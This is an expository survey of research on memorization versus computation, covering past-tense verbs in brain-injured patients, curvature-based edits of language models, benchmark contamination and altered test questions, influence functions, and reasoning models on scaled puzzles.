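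Suppose a person with a brain injury can still say "walked" but can no longer say "went". Irregular verbs may have a separate mechanism, or they may just be harder, in which case any injury would affect them first. Suppose a second person, with a different injury, can say "went" but not "walked". Difficulty can't explain both cases, because regular verbs would have to be easier for one person and harder for the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and many have taken it as evidence for two mechanisms.

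### Patients who lose one kind of verb

*A Neural Dissociation Within Language* (Ullman, Corkin and colleagues, 1997) reported a double dissociation for the past tense. One patient, who spoke haltingly after damage to the left front of the brain, gave the correct past tense for 69% of irregular verbs but only 20% of regular ones and 5% of invented ones. People with Alzheimer's disease or damage further back in the brain did worse on irregular verbs than on regular ones.

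Ullman and colleagues concluded that the brain's memory for facts stores irregular forms, while the system for learned procedures handles grammatical rules. This fits the words-and-rules theory, including the 5% for invented verbs, which have no stored past tense. In 2002 Pinker and Ullman restated the theory as two systems that work separately, with only one producing any given past tense.

### One network, two kinds of damage

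McClelland and Patterson replied in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002) that a single network can show the same pattern. They built on a 1999 model by Joanisse and Seidenberg, which takes in the sounds of a verb and produces the sounds of its past tense. The model also has a meaning unit for each verb it knows and one for "past tense". It uses the same connections for regular and irregular verbs.

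Damage to the meaning units mainly harms irregular verbs. The network generally tends to add -ed, and the meaning of a particular verb helps to override that tendency. Invented verbs have no meaning, so they depend on the sound units. Joanisse and Seidenberg could reproduce the contrast between patients by damaging one set of units or the other.

Some made-up numbers show how this is possible. Suppose the network produces a form correctly only if the total signal for it is at least 0.9:

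| Verb | Signal from sound | Signal from meaning | Total if the sound signal is halved | Total if the meaning signal is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 (fails) | 1.05 |
| Irregular | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.85 (fails) |

Each kind of damage stops one kind of verb and spares the other, although both kinds of verb use both signals. A double dissociation therefore requires only that the two kinds of verb depend on some parts to different degrees, not that rules and exceptions have separate mechanisms.

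McClelland and Patterson also argue that it makes sense for regular and irregular verbs to share connections, because most irregular verbs are partly regular. "Kept", for example, adds a t to "keep" and changes the vowel. Of 181 irregular verbs, 59% have past tenses that end in d or t, as regular ones do, and all but four preserve some part of the regular pattern. A single network can produce "kept" with the connections it uses for regular verbs, adjusting only the vowel. In Pinker and Ullman's account, the whole of "kept" comes from memory and none of it from the rule.

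### Grammar or difficult sounds?

The two sides also disagree about whether patients with halting speech have lost a rule. Regular past tenses are often harder to pronounce because the ending adds a consonant. In the verbs Ullman and colleagues used, regular past tenses ended in 2.0 consonants on average and irregular ones in 1.2.

With Bird and other colleagues, McClelland and Patterson tested ten patients who had all done better on irregular verbs. They then repeated the tests with regular and irregular forms of equal complexity:

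| Task | Original words: irregular | Original words: regular | Matched words: irregular | Matched words: regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the past tense | 37% | 20% | 26% | 29% |
| Repeating a spoken past tense | 68% | 47% | 65% | 64% |
| Reading a past tense aloud | 44% | 24% | 41% | 27% |

With matched words, the difference disappeared in the first two tasks. The researchers attribute the remaining difference in reading to irregular forms such as "ground" and "rose", which are also names of things. The repetition results support their explanation, because a person can repeat "walked" without forming a past tense.

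However, *The processing of English regular inflections* reports evidence against this account. Listeners were slower and made more errors on words ending in sounds such as t and d only when the whole ending had the form of a regular inflection. This suggests that the difficulty involves grammar as well as sound.

The proposed link between meaning and irregular verbs has exceptions too. In a group of 11 patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of word meanings, those who understood words worst also had the most trouble with irregular verbs. But *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense* cites patients who had lost word meanings but had no special trouble with irregular verbs, and others with the reverse pattern. It proposes that neither kind of knowledge depends on the other, but that the brain may store them close together because speakers have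 to learn both word by word.

Damage to the front of the brain does not always affect regular verbs most. *Broca's area and inflectional morphology* examined German and Dutch speakers with Broca's aphasia, a disorder of halting speech. Most had a selective problem with irregular forms, and none had one with regular forms. General damage to a single-mechanism network produced a similar deficit.

Recovery further complicates the comparison. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph, in *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, damaged a network that reads words aloud and then retrained it. The retraining turned a small difference between types of word into a strong dissociation. A sharp contrast in a patient may therefore partly reflect what the brain relearned after the injury.

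### Directions that matter to many texts or to few

Researchers can damage a language model much more precisely than an injury damages a brain, and they can test the same model before and after. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) to separate memorized text from more general abilities.

Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when someone changes its weights. A "direction" here means a fixed pattern of changes to many weights at once. Near the end of training, a small change in one direction raises the loss by about

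½ × curvature × (size of the change)²

For a single memorized text, the loss usually has high curvature in some direction, because reciting exact words depends on precise weights. Averaged over many texts, that direction has lower curvature than directions that many texts share. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, while another has a curvature of 100 for one memorized text and 0 for the rest. The average curvature is 1 for the first direction and 0.1 for the second. Removing the second would ruin the model's recitation of the memorized text without affecting the other 999.

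Calculating every curvature exactly would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens of general text through OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and broke each weight matrix down into pairs of input and output patterns. The curvature for each pair is roughly

average squared activity of the input pattern × average squared sensitivity of the loss to the output pattern

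The researchers ranked the pairs by this product, kept the highest until they made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to some of the MLP weights in three late layers. The ranking needs no list of memorized texts, although the researchers used some known examples to choose the layers.

### What the model lost

To measure recitation, Merullo and colleagues took passages from the training data for which the model, given 64 tokens, would reproduce the next 48 exactly. They also used famous quotations. For comparison, they tried an older method called BalancedSubnet, which learns to switch off individual weights using a list of texts to forget. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or exact recitations:

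| Test | Original model | After removing low-curvature directions | After BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
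| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Recognizing normal adjective order | 77.2 | 72.8 | 58.8 |

The curvature edit almost eliminated recitation and seriously damaged arithmetic, while performance on most logic tasks changed little. On one school math problem, the edited model gave the same reasoning as before until the last step, where it wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260.

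The higher score on logic expressions doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. In the paper's example of an improvement, the edited model applies "or" before "and" and treats "not true" as true, and these two mistakes happen to lead to the right answer.

BalancedSubnet is a useful comparison because both edits worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text by similar amounts, but one did much more harm to arithmetic and the other did much more harm to judgements of adjective order. This is a double dissociation, so greater fragility can't by itself explain the losses in arithmetic. But it doesn't show how the model does either task.

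### Does the model remember its sums?

Many readers took the study to mean that language models memorize answers to sums. Kellogg (2025), in *Surprising*, summarized it as "Math requires a lot of memorization". Goodfire's own explainer, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, encourages this reading by saying that some mathematical tasks seem to rely on "memorization-heavy" structure and comparing this to how people use multiplication tables.

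Merullo and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the model may have memorized the problems or may need narrowly used directions to calculate precisely. Their measurements can't distinguish these explanations, because average curvature depends on how widely the model uses a direction, not on what the direction does. If only one text in a thousand contains a sum, a perfect procedure for addition would be inactive for the other 999. Its average curvature would be low, and the edit could remove it along with the memorized passages.

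The results for facts also show that low curvature is not the same as storage. Common and rarer kinds of fact are both stored, but the edit barely affected common ones, such as the largest city in a country, while accuracy on rarer ones, such as the head of a company, fell by as much as 78%. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a related limit in image generators, using curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. This curvature could indicate when a generator as a whole had begun to memorize, but not how many copies of a particular image were in its training data.

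Evidence from another model makes it less likely that OLMo-2 relies on stored sums. As described in the previous section, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same neurons to add numbers and to count forward through months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) reports that changing the sum these neurons produce changes the month that Llama gives, although the researchers had to amplify the signal to many times its normal strength. Memorized answers to written sums would not explain why the month changes. But OLMo-2 may add differently from Llama, and two-digit sums are few enough for a model to memorize.

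Repeating the curvature study on a large set of sums instead of general text could test the two explanations more directly. Directions for a shared procedure should have high average curvature, since every sum would use them. Directions that each store a single answer should still look flat. Directions for partial rules would probably fall in between, depending on how many sums each rule covers.

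### Right answers beneath memorized wrong ones

Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its images, then applied the same edit. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorized label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, although training had never supplied the true labels. The classifier had been able to recognize many of these images before the edit, but its memory of the wrong labels had kept it from giving the true ones.

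In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined how memory and computation interact in such cases. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers and gave 5% of the sums answers that were wrong in every digit. For example, the training data might include 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the correct answer is 5485. No general rule for addition gives 7143, so the network has to memorize it.

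The analysis concentrated on the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000 of training, the network gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000, and eventually learned them almost perfectly while still adding new numbers correctly. The network therefore generalized before it memorized, whereas in grokking memorization comes first.

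Du and colleagues then looked at how the network processes mislabelled sums after memorizing the wrong answers. They applied its final output step to the activity in earlier layers to get a rough estimate of the answer at each stage. At layer 2, this gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized digit about 10% of the time. By layer 3, it gave the memorized digit about 100% of the time and the correct one about 0%. So for many of these sums, the network still computes the correct digit before replacing it.

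The researchers used a second task to test whether the memory depends on that computation. They trained another transformer on facts about invented people and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The network has to identify Adam's mentor to work out the answer, but it could repeat a memorized wrong answer just by recognizing the question. When the researchers removed information about the mentor from the network's activity, the memorized answers also became much less likely, though the effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions. The memory therefore depends only partly on this intermediate result.

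The addition network stores its memorized answers as small changes to neurons that otherwise follow partial rules, like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, whose correct answer is 7564, its activity dropped from 2.07 to 0.18 as the network learned to answer 6108. When the researchers reset the activity of such neurons to its values from before memorization, the network lost most of its memorized answers but still added new numbers correctly.

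Judged by its behaviour, the network uses lookup for the mislabelled sums, because each wrong answer belongs to one exact input. But internally, it stores these answers as exceptions within its mechanism for addition, not in a separate table. Similarly, in McClelland and Patterson's account, "kept" may be an adjustment to the regular past tense.

### A double dissociation with shared parts

If memory and a rule use separate mechanisms, researchers should be able to remove either one without harming the other. If the memory depends on the rule, removing the memory should leave the rule intact, but damaging the rule should also harm the memory. The experiment with Adam's mentor fits the second case.

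Yet the addition network also shows how easily a double dissociation can suggest separate mechanisms. Two of its attention heads read the thousands digits of the numbers, and two others read the hundreds digits. Du and colleagues found that disabling the thousands-digit heads harmed correct addition much more than memorized answers. Disabling the hundreds-digit heads harmed memorized answers about as much as disabling the thousands-digit heads did, but had only a mild effect on addition. A researcher who saw only these two results might conclude that the network has one mechanism for adding and another for remembering.

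A simpler explanation is that the two functions need different information. The first digit of a sum depends mostly on the thousands digits, and the hundreds digits affect it only through a carry. To recognize a particular mislabelled sum, the network has to distinguish it from many others with the same thousands digits, so it also uses the hundreds digits. The two functions can therefore share the neurons that produce the answer and still respond differently when an input is removed.

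## Altered test questions and traces of the training text

Researchers need a network's weights to damage it or trace its neurons, and many developers of large language models keep the weights private. Anyone with access to such a model can still test it on a benchmark, a published set of questions with known answers. But a high score may only mean that the questions were in the training text, a common problem called contamination. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) cites evidence that popular collections of training text contain more than half of some benchmarks, and that different methods of detecting contamination often disagree.

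The usual remedy is to alter the questions and see how far the score drops. Researchers can change irrelevant details, such as the names in a word problem. They can also change a convention, such as the number base in a sum, while keeping the procedure the same. Lookup should fail in both cases, because the altered question is not the stored one. A procedure tied to the usual convention should work with new names but not with a new base, and a fully general procedure should work with both.

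### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered the conventions of 11 tasks, including two-digit addition. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and addition works as in base 10 except that a column carries when it reaches 9 instead of 10. For 36 + 58, the right column is 6 + 8, which is nine plus five, so it gives 5 and carries 1. The left column is 3 + 5 + 1, which is exactly nine, so it gives 0 and carries 1. The answer is 105, whereas in base 10 it would be 94.

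"Reasoning or Reciting?" (Wu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models of that period on two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. To check that they understood the instruction, the models were also asked which number comes next (in base 9, 20 follows 18). They added much less accurately than in base 10, in some cases falling from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They also did worse at predicting the output of code in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and at judging whether chess openings were legal with the knights and bishops swapped.

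For addition, how common a base is mattered more than how close it is to 10. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

These results are evidence against the models having a single procedure for adding in any base, but not against their having one for base 10. If a model reads the last digit of a sum from a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix suggests, it would need a different circle for base 9, so it could have an algorithm for base 10 addition and still fail in base 9. Wu, Qiu and colleagues also found that models that did better on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the altered one, which suggests that some of the ability carries over.

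Altered questions can also be inherently harder than the originals. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) raises a similar objection about letter puzzles such as "if a b c becomes a b d, what does i j k become?" Models do badly at these when the alphabet is scrambled, but the paper attributes this to trouble with counting positions rather than with analogies.

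People would probably find base 9 harder too. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did not test people, but they expect that people could adapt given enough time. Someone who adds quickly in base 10 but slowly and with mistakes in base 9 still knows how to add, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model relies on stored answers.

### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "CAT" into "DBU". Unfamiliar shifts are hardly any harder than familiar ones, but three of the 25 possible shifts are much more common on the internet than the rest. Tutorials often use a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

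McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode sentences with each shift. It got at least half of them right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but less than 3% with any other. Other pairs of tasks showed similar gaps:

| Common task | Correct | Rare task | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
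| Write in Pig Latin ("frogs" becomes "ogsfray") | 39% | Do the same with "-uv" instead of "-ay" | 13% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

A procedure that takes the shift as an input should handle a shift of 2 about as well as shifts of 1 and 3. Decoding one shift requires only a table of 26 letters, and GPT-4 may have learned one for each of the three common shifts. It was not simply looking up whole sentences, because the messages came from ordinary news articles that few people would have put into a cipher.

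GPT-4 also did better when the answer was more probable. It decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a natural sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. Given a message with a shift of 12 that decoded to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A mistake in counting letters would produce misspelled words rather than a fluent sentence about something else.

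### A real procedure with a frequency effect on top

GPT-4 gave those answers without working through the letters. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) later had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. Writing this intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer raised GPT-4's accuracy from zero for most shifts to an average of 32%. If errors on the seven letters were independent, that would mean getting about 85% of the letters right.

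Accuracy generally fell as the shift got larger, but rose again between 20 and 25. This is what we would expect from a procedure that counts through the alphabet, with some chance of error at each step, and can count in either direction. The number of steps for a shift s is then

steps = the smaller of s and 26 − s

A shift of 25 takes only one step, because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. Accuracy rose sharply at a shift of 13, even though that shift takes the most steps and a noisy procedure alone should do worst there. This suggests that the models also drew on what they had learned about this common cipher. GPT-4's accuracy also depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging from 26% for the least likely words to 70% for the most likely.

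The models therefore seem to have followed a real but noisy procedure, while also relying on memory and favoring likely words. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the underlying arithmetic. As with GPT-J's noun endings, a frequency effect is evidence that memory contributes, but it doesn't rule out a procedure.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. For acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, although it wrote far more text for the second letters. A gap reappeared on harder items, such as sorting words that all begin with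 "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Accuracy on the cipher task still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each, changing the names and numbers but not the steps of the solution. For example, a question about Ana buying 4 boxes of 6 eggs might become one about Omar buying 7 boxes of 5 pens.

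The researchers divided the 5,000 variants into 50 sets of 100 and tested 25 models. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the scores on the 50 sets, as would be expected if the original questions had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied a lot between sets, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, scored only negligibly lower on the variants, on average, than on the original questions.

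Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main test on 20 of the models to check whether the drops were larger than expected by chance. With only 100 original questions, one lucky answer raises the score by a percentage point. Their statistical model allowed each question its own difficulty, and they refitted it 2,000 times on random selections of the templates. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change.

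They also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. They measured this with

digit load = log₁₀(first number) + log₁₀(second number) + …

which goes up by 1 whenever one of the numbers becomes ten times larger. Allowing for digit load removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. A model that makes more mistakes with larger numbers has a weakness in arithmetic, but it has not necessarily memorized the original questions.

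Długosz and colleagues then tried four other ways of asking the questions, two of which had the models write a short program for a computer to run. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant in any of the four formats. A non-significant drop doesn't prove there is no effect, and contamination may still have raised some scores. But the evidence no longer supports a general conclusion about how language models solve these problems.

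### Clauses that should not matter

In *GSM-Symbolic*, accuracy fell most when a question included an added clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit someone picked was smaller than average. These clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65%. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, describes a repeat of this test in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. It accepted a clause that made four of the boys siblings of some of the girls, because this changes no count, but rejected one that gave an item's price last month as €12, because a reader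 might reasonably use that price. On the 117 questions, the drop was between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Many of the "wrong" answers may therefore have been sensible readings of ambiguous questions. However, a language model filtered the clauses and may have removed the ones that confuse language models most. When a second model judged the clauses, it kept 36% instead of 12%, and the drop was again indistinguishable from zero. People would make better judges, since the question is whether a careful human reader would ignore the clause. The results do show that the newer models can ignore an extra number when it is clearly irrelevant to the answer.

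### Disguised puzzles and stories

Linguistics olympiad puzzles give a few examples from an unfamiliar language, and the solver has to work out the rules. LingOly, a benchmark described in *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025), contains 1,133 problems from 90 such puzzles. Each puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, but a model may have learned the language, or the puzzle itself, from its training text.

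A later version, LingOly-TOO, changes the spelling of words in the puzzles to control for memorization. For example, consistently replacing each letter with another could turn the Swahili words "mtoto" (child) and "watoto" (children) into "pkuku" and "lekuku". A solver can still see that the start of the word marks the plural, but knowing Swahili no longer helps. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) instead removes examples from the puzzle and records which questions depend on them. A model that still answers correctly without a necessary example must be guessing or getting the answer from somewhere other than the puzzle.

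Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, applied the idea of disguise to stories. They took six tests based on television shows, films and novels, and replaced the characters' names with names from another culture, so that "Sheldon" became "Jie Zhang". They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. These are GPT-4o's scores on four of the tests:

| Test | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
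| Guessing who is speaking | 78.2 | 32.0 |
| Identifying roles in a crime show | 50.1 | 32.9 |
| Answering questions about dialogue | 44.3 | 38.6 |
| Judging a character's personality | 56.0 | 52.0 |

The abstract gives the largest drop as 45.2%, while the first row of the table shows a drop of 46.2 points. Difficulty doesn't explain the drop, because the scores of three people who tried both versions differed by at most 2.2 points between them.

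The drop still doesn't show that the models were answering from memorized scripts. Someone who knows a show can guess the speaker from the character's habits and relationships, and that knowledge is tied to the name. Jiang and Ferraro gave the models short descriptions of the renamed characters, which made little difference, but a short description can't replace everything a model has learned about Sheldon. The much smaller drops in the last two rows suggest that the models relied less on such knowledge when the answer was in the passage itself.

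### Completing a question from its first part

A more direct test for contamination is to give a model the beginning of a benchmark question and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Other researchers had found that these models improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even when training rewarded them at random. Llama models gained little or nothing from such training.

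One question in MATH-500 begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From those words alone, Qwen2.5-7B continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the original, and then gave the correct answer, 7. The researchers repeated the test on all 500 questions, using the first 60% of each, and on a benchmark published after the models:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
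|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completes the question exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gives the correct answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Newer benchmark: completes the question exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Newer benchmark: gives the correct answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training text contained many of the questions, but weaker evidence that the model looks up the answers. In the example, Qwen first recited the question and then wrote out a solution, so it may have solved the problem in the ordinary way once it had the full wording.

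Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether contamination explained the gains from random rewards by generating new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training text. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. The models' accuracy also fell as the problems required more steps, which fits a calculation with some chance of error at each step.

The completion test can miss memorization or indicate it where there is none. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) tried the test on seven models, using problems from a 2026 mathematics contest held after their release. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models still completed 6.2% exactly, because such problems often end with a short request that a model can guess, such as "Find m+n". Given 60% or less, they completed none exactly, so the Qwen2.5-Math result, which was obtained with 60%, holds up. Anand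 also compared each model's completions with those of other model families, to discount endings that any model could guess, and still found a clear sign of memorization in Qwen2.5.

A model that fails this test may still have seen the questions in training. Anand examined two models that the company DeepSeek made by further training Qwen2.5-Math models. They completed almost no questions that other models couldn't also complete, although the original models had probably memorized many of the questions. Further training may remove the ability to recite a question while leaving some of the benefit of having seen it.

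Even on a clean benchmark, a model can score well by using a shortcut. Habibi and colleagues trained a small model to write database queries without showing it the database's column names. The requests used synonyms, such as "url" for a column called "website", so the model should have needed the list of names. On new requests it still got 93.5% of the table and column names right, presumably because it had learned which words usually go together. They propose checking inside the network whether the column name affects the answer through a consistent layer. A model trained with the names passed this check on 76% of examples, but the model trained without them also passed on 59%, so the check separates the two only roughly.

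### Tracing an answer back to documents

All of these tests use a model's answers to infer what it learned. Influence functions instead estimate how much each document in the training text contributed to a particular answer. Measuring a document's contribution exactly would require removing it, training the model again and comparing the two models, which would take far too long for millions of documents.

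An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model. It calculates how giving the document slightly more emphasis in training would shift the weights, and then how that shift would change the probability of the answer. For a network with a single weight, the calculation is

influence = (push from the document ÷ curvature) × effect of the weight on the answer

The push is how strongly training on the document would raise the weight. High curvature, as in the previous section, means the rest of the training data hold the weight in place. With a push of 2 and a curvature of 4, the weight shifts by 0.5 for each unit of extra emphasis on the document. If raising the weight by 1 raises the log probability of the answer by 3, the document's influence is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A document with a negative influence makes the answer less likely. For billions of weights, researchers have to approximate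 the curvature, and they use a refinement of K-FAC, the method Merullo and colleagues used.

### Answers for facts, procedures for sums

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million documents from the models' training text, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each answer. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or a simple equation. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%, to see whether any contained the answer:

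| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed how to solve the problem. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in formulas or computer code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, despite the different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such overlap. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones.

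For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the answer to at least one step in documents that ranked below the top 500. Answers missing from the top 500 were therefore often present elsewhere in the sample. For the slope and equation questions, the researchers found answers to only three steps in lower-ranked documents, so the other answers may have been missing from the top 500 only because they were missing from the whole sample.

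The 2.5 billion tokens were also only a sample of the training text, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely for such simple calculations. Their method covered only the MLP weights and left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In a separate test of the method, they removed the documents it scored as most influential from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random, so the scores reflect a causal effect, at least in that setting.

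The findings make lookup unlikely for the arithmetic questions, because documents containing the answers were available and had little influence. They also count against copying from sums with nearby numbers, since the influential documents often used much larger or smaller numbers. But they don't show whether the model uses an algorithm or a set of heuristics. A model would also learn a rule about last digits from many documents and apply it to many sums, so such heuristics could produce the same pattern of influence.

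## Reasoning models on larger puzzles and on new mathematics

Reasoning models work through problems that need hundreds of consecutive steps by writing a chain of thought. To test whether the models follow a procedure, researchers have given them larger and larger versions of the same puzzles, so that stored answers should soon stop helping. AI systems provided a different kind of evidence in 2026, when they began to prove famous mathematical results that nobody had proved before.

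### Multiplication before reasoning models

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models multiply by following steps or by matching pieces of problems they have seen. They drew each multiplication as a graph of intermediate results. For 7 × 49, the graph contains 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the last digit, 3, and a carry of 6. It also contains 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carry gives 34. Joining 34 and 3 gives 343.

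GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps did not solve this, and neither did spending $50,000 to continue for 420,000 training steps in the hope of grokking.

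Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched pieces of a problem to calculations they had seen in training. The partial calculations needed for a problem had usually appeared more often in the training data when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. This is only a correlation, since common calculations may also be easier for other reasons. The models' written steps were also unreliable. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the steps.

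### Apple's four puzzles

Researchers at Apple tested the first generation of reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, avoided mathematics benchmarks partly because of contamination. People had scored higher on a 2025 mathematics contest than on the 2024 one, while models had scored lower, possibly because the 2024 questions were in their training text. The researchers used four puzzles instead:

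| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one gap | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat | 11 trips for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

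The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, and the disks start on one of them with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

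The researchers compared reasoning models with similar standard models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move failed the attempt.

Shojaee and colleagues found three regimes. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both types' accuracy fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, then shorter near the point of collapse, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left.

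The researchers also tested the models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping with an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. Critics of language models saw the study as confirmation of their view. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued that it showed that even reasoning models do not reason reliably beyond what they were trained on.

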